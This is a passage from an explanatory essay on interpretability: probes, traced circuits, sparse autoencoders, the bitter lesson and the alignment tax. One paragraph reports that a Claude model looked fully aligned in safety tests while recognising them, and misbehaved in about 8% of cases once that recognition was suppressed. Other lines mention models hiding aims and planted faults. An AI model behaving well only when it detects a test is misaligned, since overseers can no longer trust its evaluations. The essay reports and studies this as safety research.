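Manning later helped to test how much this matters. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained syntax probes on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also tested whether each model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". Probe scores explained only about 5% of the variation in grammatical performance, which is no more than chance could produce. For some of the hardest pairs, they also checked whether the probe had found the one link that mattered, such as the link between subject and verb. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40–60% of the time. A good probe score is therefore a poor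 guide to how a model will behave, although the models' grammar scores lay fairly close together, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

Showing that a model uses some information requires changing that information. Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the model's numbers and measure what happens to its predictions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) divides this test into four questions:

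1. Do the numbers contain the property?
2. Does the model predict words less accurately without it?
3. Does removing the property do more damage than removing the same amount of random information?
4. Does putting the property back restore most of the performance?

Some models pass tests of this kind. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an LSTM that became better at matching verbs to subjects when researchers corrected its internal record of whether the subject was singular or plural. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) reports that changing pretrained BERT's internal representation of syntax changed its output, but found no such effect in a version fine-tuned to answer questions. A negative result is less conclusive, though, because a model may keep a second copy of the information that the edit misses.

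### How a small transformer combines rules

Brenden Lake, who helped to create SCAN, also worked on a study that explains how one transformer composes. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, trained a network on puzzles like this one:

- **Question:** B S A
- **Colours:** A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- **Rule:** A S D = pink red

The rule shows that S reverses the order of its two arguments, so the answer is "red blue". Each puzzle assigns the colours and rules afresh, so the network has to work them out from the puzzle. After training on 10,000 puzzles, it solved 98% of 2,000 other puzzles with new combinations of assignments.

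The network has two layers that read the puzzle and two that write the answer, with eight attention heads of each type per layer. Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find which heads mattered. On this puzzle, the circuit works as follows:

1. In the list of colours, each letter receives the position of its copy in the question. A receives "third" and B receives "first".
2. Each colour receives the position of its letter, so red is now marked "third" and blue "first".
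3. In the rule, each colour on the right receives the position of its letter on the left. Pink belongs to D, which is third, and red belongs to A, which is first.
4. To write the first colour of the answer, the network reads the first colour in the rule, pink, and picks up "third".
5. The output head attends to the colour marked "third" in step 2, which is red, and the network writes "red".
6. The second colour in the rule carries the mark "first", which leads to blue.

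The positions act as variables, although nobody built this into the network. "Third" stands for whatever comes third in the question, much as x in λx.state(x) stands for whatever the function is applied to.

Switching off the heads in steps 1 and 2 destroyed the position marks that later steps need. A more demanding test swapped the marks for A and B in step 1 and left the other side of the calculation alone. If the account is right, a search for "third" should then lead to blue. The output head's attention did move from red to blue. Random damage would have scattered it, so this is good evidence that the circuit works as described.

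The swap redirected the main output head, but other heads do similar work, so Tang and colleagues have not shown that the swap changes the whole written answer. The tracing also took a lot of manual effort, even though the network has only four layers.

### Features and circuits in large models

Large models are harder to analyse, partly because of superposition. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated features.

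A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this. It rewrites a list of numbers h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, h ≈ Σ zⱼfⱼ, where fⱼ is a feature's direction and zⱼ is its strength. Training minimises

‖h − Σ zⱼfⱼ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises using many features at once. The result looks like Steerling's sum over concepts, but researchers fit it after training, and the model does not compute with it.

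Barez and colleagues describe several faults in autoencoders. When researchers train two autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Rare features tend to vary more than frequent, clear ones, which is a problem for safety work, where the feature of interest may well be rare. A feature can also have gaps. One that seems to mean "starts with S" may stay inactive on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Someone who relied on it as a detector would miss such cases without any warning.

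Researchers use circuit tracing to try to connect features into a chain of causes. One version replaces a model's feed-forward layers with cross-layer transcoders, which compute the layers' outputs from readable features. For a single prompt, researchers add a correction at every layer so that the replacement matches the original exactly. Like the remainder in Steerling, these corrections guarantee the match however little the features explain. Without them, the replacement for an 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the prompts.

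Circuit tracing of this type also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. In the colour puzzle, attention heads carried out every step of the circuit, so the method would not have explained the part that did the composing.

The replacement is large, too, because the features in each layer can affect every later layer. For a model with L layers, each d numbers wide, and e features for every number, it needs about

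(ed²/2)(L² + 3L)

parameters. A model with Steerling's 32 layers and width of 4,096 would need about 300 billion parameters at e = 32, although the model itself has only 8 billion.

### Why some researchers gave up on a full account

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then changed course. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that they had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations from a given number of features, but could not tell what a given reconstruction error meant for understanding the model. They learned more from practical tasks, where the results were often disappointing. For example, they had expected a classifier based on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

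The team now practises what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a measurable task connected to a safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and accept a partial understanding if it helps. The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. This figure is approximate because the subtraction removed only part of the recognition and may have disturbed the model in other ways. Still, the experiment exposed a problem in a leading model of the time that ordinary tests had missed.

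Lack of time was another reason. In Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview, Neel Nanda says that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead" because competition will push companies to deploy very powerful systems before anyone can understand them deeply. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were taking the pragmatic approach.

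Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, disagrees. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal statement, Gao compares using simple tools to finding a bug by printing a few of a program's values. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which lets a programmer see every step and discover mistaken assumptions. Such understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be hiding its aims. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

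Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding, but sees progress on weaker ones. A well-known 2022 explanation of a simple behaviour involved a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Sparse models now do something similar with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, though researchers had to train those models specially. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* is also hopeful, and states the company's belief that people can build understandable frontier systems.

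One reply to Gao challenges the goal itself. To be certain of any answer about a model, one would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in it overturns that answer, which would require knowing the whole model. This is a strong objection to certainty, but not to Gao's research, because a partial account can still make one explanation much more likely than another. The pragmatic team claims only that more researchers should work on problems where they can measure success. It does not claim that ambitious work is useless, as its critics sometimes suggest.

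### Whether there is anything to interpret

Some critics think both groups are looking for something that can't exist. In *New Research Vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn*, an article for Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba argues that explaining a decision means working backwards from the result to its parts. A symbolic system keeps a record of how it combined the parts, but a neural network merges them into numbers, and Saba says this loses them. If a neuron's output is 0.87, infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could have produced it. Saba concludes that nobody can ever explain such a network's decisions.

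But symbolic steps often can't be reversed either. In the "walks and sings" example, {John} is the overlap of {John, Mary} and {John, Sue}, and also of many other pairs of sets. The inspector doesn't have to work backwards from {John}, because the table shows both sets. Researchers can record a network's steps in the same way. If the recorded weights were 0.5 and 0.37 and both inputs were 1, this neuron reached 0.87 by adding 0.5 and 0.37.

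It matters whether people can interpret the recorded numbers, and in the colour puzzle they could. Tang and colleagues identified numbers that stood for positions, explained how the network used them, and correctly predicted the effect of swapping two of them. One such case is enough to refute the claim that explanation is impossible in principle. It also supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

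Two parts of the older argument still hold. First, Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why minds are always systematic, and nothing in a transformer's design guarantees that training will produce a circuit like this one, which the network learned from puzzles that required exactly this skill. Second, Woydt and colleagues (2025) maintain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that no neural network has yet learned human-like systematic compositionality, and a circuit for one small task doesn't settle that.

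Saba's point about multiple solutions also applies to sparse autoencoders. The numbers in h are known exactly, but different dictionaries can rebuild them about equally well. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating a set of features as one valid approximation rather than as the model's true parts. A dictionary is provably unique if its directions are close enough to perpendicular to one another, but the features of large language models probably overlap too much for that proof to apply.

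### Written reasoning

Ordinary models also came to produce readable intermediate steps without a special architecture. When a language model writes out its working before it answers, the working becomes part of its input and can influence the answer. Anyone can also read it. When GPT-3 miscounted "thrice" in a SCAN command, for example, a reader could see which step had gone wrong. Researchers first used prompts to get models to write out their working, and developers now train models to do it.

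Checking a model's written steps resembles checking the middle rows of Montague's table, except that each step in the table can use only its immediate inputs. A transformer writing its fourth step can still draw on the whole prompt, and can do part of the work in its layers without writing it down, so the text may leave out something that decided the answer. One way to test a written step is to change it and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model either did not depend on that step or corrected the change.

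Nanda and colleagues list reading a model's written reasoning among the simple methods to try before more elaborate ones. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Written reasoning arose as a by-product of how people prompted and trained the models, so further training can also remove it.

### Comparison with built-in transparency

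Post-hoc methods reach much larger models than the transparent designs do, but the most complete explanation comes from the smallest network.

| Method | What becomes readable | Evidence that the model uses it | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | grammatical links between words | weak, since probe scores do not predict grammatical performance | up to 8 billion parameters |
| Circuit traced by hand | the main steps of one task | strong, since a swap had the predicted effect | four layers |
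| Sparse autoencoder | features in a layer's numbers | must be tested feature by feature | frontier models |
| Circuit tracing | how features affect each other, given the attention patterns | partial, with about 50% agreement after full replacement | 18 layers in that test |
| Subtracting a direction | one chosen property | behaviour changed roughly as expected | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Written reasoning | steps in ordinary language | varies, and has to be tested case by case | frontier models |

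The transparent designs show a similar pattern, but building transparency in provides more stability. If Guide Labs retrained Steerling, the same 33,732 labels would belong to the same variables, although the variables might not behave identically. By contrast, two autoencoders for the same model may share fewer than half of their features.

Post-hoc analysis takes less computing at first. According to Barez and colleagues, training the transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model slightly larger than Steerling, took about 3,844 processor-hours. Steerling's main training run took roughly 160,000, about 40 times as many, though the chips may not be strictly comparable. But researchers have to fit new transcoders for each new model, then check how much of the model the transcoders capture.

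## Arguments for and against carrying the lesson over to alignment

The pessimistic forecast for transparent architectures depends on its third step, the claim that whatever held back the semantics programs also affects the newer designs. People who accept this step usually rely on the general claim that AI methods with built-in human knowledge lose in the long run. They often add that developers won't use any safety method that makes their systems less capable.

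### The bitter lesson

The general claim comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues there that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have eventually outperformed other methods by a large margin.

In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching enormous numbers of positions. This dismayed researchers who had tried to encode what people understand about chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed edge and shape detectors.

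Sutton explains the pattern roughly as follows:

1. Researchers work as if computing power were fixed, because it changes little during a single project.
2. On that assumption, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system, and at first it does help.
3. The added knowledge complicates the system and makes it harder to benefit from more computing power.
4. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a simpler system that can use it catches up and then overtakes.

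Much of this fits the semantics programs. Tree-structured networks, for example, were slightly ahead of comparable sequence models until BERT overtook both. The logical grammars fit less well, because they mainly lacked vocabulary and factual knowledge, so data mattered as well as cheap computation.

Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them and build only methods that can discover those contents. This matters for transparent designs because, if he is right, any list of concepts short enough for people to read will miss much of what a capable model uses.

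However, Sutton chose the examples knowing how they had turned out, and left out successes of explicit structure such as compilers. Even the vision example is less clear-cut than it looks because, as Sutton notes, the winning networks kept convolution. Convolution builds in the human knowledge that the same patterns can appear anywhere in an image, but lets the network learn which patterns to look for. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict, and claims only that they tend to in practice.

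Researchers can measure this for a particular design. Step 3 implies a penalty that grows with compute. Madsen and colleagues saw no such growth in their small models with a concept module, though they tested only a narrow range.

### Twenty years of vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, checked whether computer vision had moved in the direction Sutton describes. They sampled about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading vision conference, from 2005 to 2024. They used three language models to score each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as how far the method relies on learning rather than engineering.

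Scores for learning and for scalability rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for search did not rise in the same way, although Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale.

Yousefi and Collins also tested whether papers that fit the lesson had more influence. For each year they fitted the line

log(citations) = a + bS,

where S is the sum of the five scores. In 2015, b was 0.141. One extra point out of 50 therefore went with e^0.141 ≈ 1.15 times as many citations, or 15% more.

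| Year | b | Share of the variation in citations that S explains |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.005 | 0.0% |
| 2015 | 0.141 | 17.0% |
| 2017 | 0.182 | 13.3% |
| 2019 | 0.061 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | −0.017 | 0.2% |
| 2024 | 0.127 | 9.2% |

Yousefi and Collins conclude that Sutton's principles have become increasingly important in computer vision, but their yearly figures look more like a burst when deep learning arrived, followed by an uneven decline and a partial recovery.

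The study is weak evidence for Sutton's main claim, because citations measure what researchers found useful or fashionable and can't show how a structured method would have performed with the same computing power. No human experts checked the scores, and the language models may have recognised famous papers and rated them higher.

Choosing a good representation can still help in vision. Researchers at Brown University (2026) accept that the lesson has held in that field, but note that models of 3D objects learn from fewer than a million examples and a model of CT scans from 150,000, far fewer than models of flat images use. They add that this apparent efficiency still needs to be measured properly.

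### Why a safe method has to keep up

A transparent design could work well and still do little for safety if the most powerful systems use something else. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in 2017. Christiano wrote that avoiding dangerous AI is easy, since one can build a spreadsheet instead, and that the question is how much one has to give up. Christiano therefore looked for safe systems as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means.

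Suppose nine out of ten companies adopt a safe design that doubles their costs. The tenth keeps the ordinary design, offers a better system at the same price and takes their customers. Without an agreement or a law, the most capable systems come from whoever accepts the most risk. Governments could make the safe design compulsory, but each would worry about its country falling behind others. It is also harder to keep everyone to an agreement when the safe design costs more.

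Alignment researchers call this extra burden an alignment tax. *Alignment tax* describes Christiano's distinction between finding ways to pay the tax and to reduce it. Researchers can reduce it by advancing algorithms that are easier to align, which is the hope behind transparent architectures, or by making existing algorithms easier to align, which is the aim of post-hoc analysis.

Christiano would count a method as a success if the share of resources it needs falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. Steerling's concept module meets this standard for parameters if its list of concepts stays fixed. Sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, fall far short of it. But the standard is so strict that a design that always needed 10% more compute would fail it, and Christiano expects society to accept some overhead for safety.

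### A compute penalty measured in time

How long a penalty delays a transparent model depends on how fast computing power grows. Suppose a transparent design needs k times as much compute as an ordinary one to reach the same ability, and the compute in the largest training runs grows g-fold a year. If an ordinary model uses compute C today, its transparent equivalent needs kC. After t years developers can use gᵗC, so they can match today's model when gᵗ = k, or

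t = ln k / ln g.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range: fourfold to sixfold).

| Extra compute (k) | Lag if g = 4 | Lag if g = 5 | Lag if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 100 times | 3.3 years | 2.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 years | 4.3 years | 3.9 years |

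Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a comparison. Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) calculated that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. It also reported in *Data Insights* that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

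The formula can also be used to calculate k from a lag. A lag of 93 days corresponds to k = 5^(93/365), or about 1.5, and 177 days to about 2.2. A transparent design that needed twice the compute would therefore trail by about as much as Ergo does. One that needed 100 times the compute would have reached only the level of early 2024.

These figures assume that the transparent model's developer can increase its spending as fast as the leaders do. Most of the fivefold growth comes from spending, since training costs rise 3.5-fold a year while chip performance per dollar rises only 1.49-fold. A developer on a fixed budget, helped only by cheaper chips, would need ln 2 / ln 1.49, or 1.7 years, to overcome a twofold penalty and 11.5 years to overcome a hundredfold one. Spending growth varies even among the leaders. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold,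 according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Growth in compute may also slow. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their most economical length around 2027. Epoch AI also says the top companies may soon use so much of the world's computing power that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the lag would be nine months for k = 2 and five years for k = 100. The ordinary models would also improve more slowly, so a longer lag would not necessarily mean a larger gap in ability.

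The formula leaves out better training methods. An improvement that works for both designs shortens the lag, because each unit of compute achieves more every year, but one that works only for the ordinary design lengthens it. Developers create most of their methods and software for the ordinary design, so an unusual architecture is likely to miss some of these improvements.

The formula also leaves out the compute needed to run a model. If a transparent model needs 100 times as much compute per answer as its ordinary equivalent, waiting won't change that ratio. And k may not be fixed. If sparse models can never match the best ordinary ones, as their developers suspect, no wait would be long enough.

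### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018).

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. It takes more than 130 factors into account, and the company keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that fits in four lines:

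1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program chose these rules by minimising

(share of cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, the program keeps a rule only if it reduces the share of errors by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, this model and COMPAS had similar rates of both false alarms and missed cases. The short model is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake.

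Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by reading its models and correcting the data errors it found that way.

These examples are weaker evidence about language models than they may seem. COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and Rudin points out that people could probably interpret it if the company published the formula. Rudin also limits the main claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and prior offences. A language model starts from a string of tokens, and most of the task is working out which features matter, which is the part the handwritten grammars failed at.

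For harder material such as images, Rudin makes the weaker claim that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. This is the claim that matters for alignment. Existing language models are consistent with it if "some forms" means a readable last step, but tracing the whole computation has required a lot of resources.

Rudin is equally critical of explaining opaque models afterwards. A completely faithful explanation would be equal to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. This is a strong objection to using a second model that only imitates the outputs of the first. It is a weaker objection to an account of a single circuit, which can be accurate about one task without describing the rest of the network.

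### Built-in content and built-in form

Sutton warns mainly against building in what people have already discovered. The logical grammars built in such knowledge one dictionary entry at a time. Newer transparent designs learn most of their content. A language model wrote nearly all of Steerling's labels, and OpenAI's sparse model learned to close a quotation without being given a rule for it. Sutton's argument could even support these designs, because they restrict only the form of what the model learns.

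The best reply is that a restriction on form is also a piece of human knowledge and may be wrong. A concept module assumes that a model's final state divides usefully into topics people can name. When Guide Labs forced a small model to rely on concepts alone, its predictions got worse, so some of what the model used did not fit that form. Sutton would expect this problem to grow as models discover ideas people don't have.

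The newer designs therefore mostly avoid the burden of handwork. The risk that people have chosen the wrong units remains, and researchers have so far tested it only on fairly weak models.

### Buyers who might accept a weaker model

The semantics programs competed mainly on accuracy. A transparent model would also let buyers check how it works, and some might accept lower accuracy in return. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, the harm from a flawed model outweighs the extra work of building a readable one.

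Open-weight models show that a model can lag behind the most capable ones and still attract users. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the most intelligent model, but once an open model can do a given task, it does it far more cheaply. Users who wait for the open model get a lower price. A transparent model would probably be both weaker and more expensive, so it would need buyers who value inspection enough to pay for it.

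Such buyers exist, but the inspection they want may not be the kind alignment needs. A hospital that can check a diagnosis avoids its own mistakes and lawsuits. When a company pays to find out whether its model has hidden aims, much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, so customers will tend to buy too little of that kind of safety, as they do with clean air.

Rudin proposes two rules that could change the incentives. The stricter rule would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well, so it would not help a readable model that scores even slightly lower. The milder rule would make sellers of opaque models report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Buyers would then know how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a readable model, and sellers would have to try the readable methods first.

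### Readable parts in an unreadable whole

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raises a different problem, that combining interpretable pieces does not necessarily produce an interpretable system. This problem would remain even if transparency required no trade-offs. Wentworth understands how transistors work, how to connect them into a processor, how to write a compiler and how to program a neural network. He also understands how these parts fit together, but not what goes on inside a trained network.

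A puzzle from arithmetic shows how this can happen. It starts with a positive whole number, which is halved if it is even, or tripled and increased by one if it is odd, and the process repeats until it reaches 1. Each step depends only on the number before it and is easy to check. Yet the process takes 10 steps from 26 and 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 on the way, and that difference is hard to see from the two rules alone.

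The principle of compositionality does not guarantee that a person can follow how the parts determine the whole. Montague's table for "John walks and sings" is easy to follow partly because it has only five rows. If a system had a billion equally clear rows, an inspector could check any one of them and still not know what the system would do next.

Wentworth directs the argument at plans that divide a network, or a problem, into many tiny pieces and assign people to check each one. Checking that a single logic gate behaves properly would do almost nothing to stop a malicious program. The more pieces there are, the more the difficulty lies in putting them back together.

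Critics reply that engineers build huge systems that people can understand, such as chip factories and the Linux operating system, whose core has tens of millions of lines of code. Engineers manage this by grouping parts into larger units that others can use without knowing what is inside, so a programmer who saves a file doesn't have to think about transistors. Interpretable parts can therefore make an interpretable whole if someone arranges them for that purpose.

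This is a good answer to the claim that it can't be done, but Wentworth's argument does not go that far. It is less helpful for current transparent models, because nobody arranges the circuits of a sparse network into larger units with simple descriptions, and training does little to encourage such an arrangement. The engineering examples also fall short of what alignment needs, since programmers who understand Linux well still find dangerous flaws in it. One critic conceded that the real difficulty may be that equally powerful opaque systems are much easier to build, which returns to Christiano's point about competition.

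### What earlier forecasters expected

People worried about AI asked for readable systems long before language models existed. In 1977 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" so that control would stay in human hands. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted her in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), which summarised what many researchers thought.

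Muehlhauser quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that if a system learns from data using a complicated neural network, it might be nearly impossible to find out why it made a judgement. They wrote that a system using decision trees or Bayesian networks, which lay out rules or probabilities explicitly, would be much easier to inspect.

The case for decision trees over neural networks was a comparison of the two methods, not a forecast of which would win. It holds up well for small systems with named variables. But the most capable systems turned out to be neural networks, and it gave little guidance on how to make those safe. The warning about neural networks was partly right. Researchers can now explain some judgements of some networks, but they cannot fully explain any leading model.

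Muehlhauser expected capability and transparency to remain in tension, and they did over the next decade. He advised investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in making opaque methods more transparent. Much of the later effort went into opaque methods, because companies were building opaque systems.

Muehlhauser also asked whether transparent methods stay transparent as they grow. A logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is hard to say which would be clearer if one had 100,000 rules and the other 100,000 nodes. As the English Resource Grammar grew, any single analysis stayed readable, but the rules became harder to grasp as a whole.

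Yudkowsky went further in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded that October, saying it seemed too optimistic to count on making a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" safe afterwards. Muehlhauser compared the alternative, designing for safety from the start, to the way engineers build autopilot software. Companies have since done roughly what Yudkowsky doubted, by training a general model first and shaping its behaviour later. This has produced useful assistants, but it does not refute the worry, since safety training can leave a planted fault in place.

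In 2021 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made the more specific prediction that future AI systems would probably store and share much of their knowledge as "quasilinguistic neural representations". These are graphs like those of AMR, but each node holds a learned vector instead of a word. In a graph for "dogs chase cats", the vector for the dogs could record a precise mixture of size, breed and mood that no single word expresses.

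Drexler's reasoning began with memory. Drexler thought it implausible that training a trillion-parameter network was the best way to store a fact such as the 824th digit of pi. A system could look the fact up in an outside store, and a store made for machines would not have to use human language. Drexler hoped that people could read and correct such a store more easily than a network's weights. Even in the worst plausible case, they would know an entry's topic.

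Drexler was right that AI systems would use outside stores of knowledge, since they now routinely look things up in documents and databases. But they mostly retrieve ordinary text, and graphs of vectors have not become a standard way of storing knowledge. Like Kenneth Church, Drexler identified a real need and predicted a more structured solution than the one developers adopted. In Drexler's case, the adopted solution was easier to read than the one he predicted, because anyone can open a text file and check what it says.
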